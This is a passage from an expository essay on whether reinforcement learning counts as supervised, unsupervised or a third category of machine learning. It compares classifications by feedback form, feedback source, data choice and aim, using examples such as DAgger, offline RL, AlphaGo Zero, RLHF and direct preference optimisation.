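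Other sources classify reinforcement learning as supervised. The University of Queensland's *Learning Rules* lists "Supervised Learning with Reinforcement" next to "Supervised Learning with a Teacher", and reserves "unsupervised" for networks that get no external feedback. One neural-network course classifies it both ways. Its page on *Reinforcement Learning* (unrelated to the 2024 overview of that name) calls the method "a kind of supervised learning" because the environment gives some feedback. A second page, Willamette University's *Non-Supervised Learning*, includes it among ways to learn from data without target outputs. The two pages agree about how the method works but classify it by different features.

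In 1973, Widrow and colleagues called their blackjack method "learning with a critic" and distinguished it from both learning with a teacher and unsupervised learning. Their name is better than "without a teacher" because it indicates that somebody or something judges the results, without suggesting that the judge knows the right answers.

In *Reinforcement learning and linguistic convention*, Christiano cites Barto and treats reinforcement learning as the broad category that includes supervised learning. The fact that labels can be converted into rewards supports this choice. Christiano considers the essential feature to be that the algorithm receives its objective as numbers. The "environment" can be whatever computes those numbers, including a human reviewer or a board game, and an "action" can be internal, such as forming a representation of the data.

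This is consistent, but it makes the category very large. Christiano intends it to cover most of modern machine learning and admits that people normally use the term much more narrowly. Next-word prediction would count as reinforcement learning, even though the model is given the correct word every time and doesn't need to explore. The broad category is suitable for discussing how to control systems that optimise any concrete feedback, which is Christiano's purpose, but it is less useful for explaining how pole balancing differs from reading handwriting.

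### Four ways of sorting

The disagreements come down to which feature defines the categories. Four are in use:

| Feature | Where deep RL falls | Cases that complicate it |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the feedback | Apart from supervised learning, because it gets scores instead of correct outputs | Rewards that already identify the right action |
| Source of the feedback | Divided, since people wrote some rewards for a task and not others | Next-word prediction, which has labels but no judgement about the developer's task |
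| Who chooses the data | Mostly apart from both, because the learner's behaviour produces its data | Offline RL and DAgger |
| Aim | In a class of its own, because it tries to earn the most reward | Christiano's usage, in which every loss is a reward |

Classifying methods by the form of their training signal gives the clearest answer and keeps nearly all deep RL in one category. The exceptions are rewards that amount to labels, such as a pass-or-fail mark when there are only two possible actions.

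**Who chooses the data** often gives the same classification as the type of feedback, but not always. DAgger's learner gets correct actions from an expert, as in supervised learning, but helps determine which situations the expert labels. Offline RL learns from scores, but its data set is fixed. If data collection were the defining feature, offline RL would no longer be reinforcement learning, and supervised learners that choose which examples to have labelled would be closer to reinforcement learning. Barto and Dietterich, who relied on both features, wrote that modern algorithms can blur these distinctions and doubted that definitive definitions would be of much use.

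Classifying by **aim** supports Sutton and Barto's view that reinforcement learning is a third category, and explains why supervised steps inside an algorithm don't determine how to classify the whole algorithm. AlphaGo Zero trains its network to copy the moves its search selects, and upside-down RL trains only on labels. In both, the program generates those labels to win more games or earn more reward, and replaces them as it improves.

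**Source** is the feature that matters to the critics, and sorting by it gives different groups than sorting by the other features. OpenAI Five's reward would be grouped with the surveyor's floor plans, because people wrote both for a particular task. The curious agent's reward would be grouped with k-means. Sorting by source classifies reward functions rather than learning methods, so it can't put deep RL as a whole into either category.

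Direct preference optimisation and RLHF both train language models on human preferences, but whether they belong in the same category depends on the criterion. Direct preference optimisation is supervised learning in the form of its training signal and in its data, while the last step of RLHF is reinforcement learning on both counts. The two belong together if methods are classified by the source of the signal, because both depend on the same kind of human choices.
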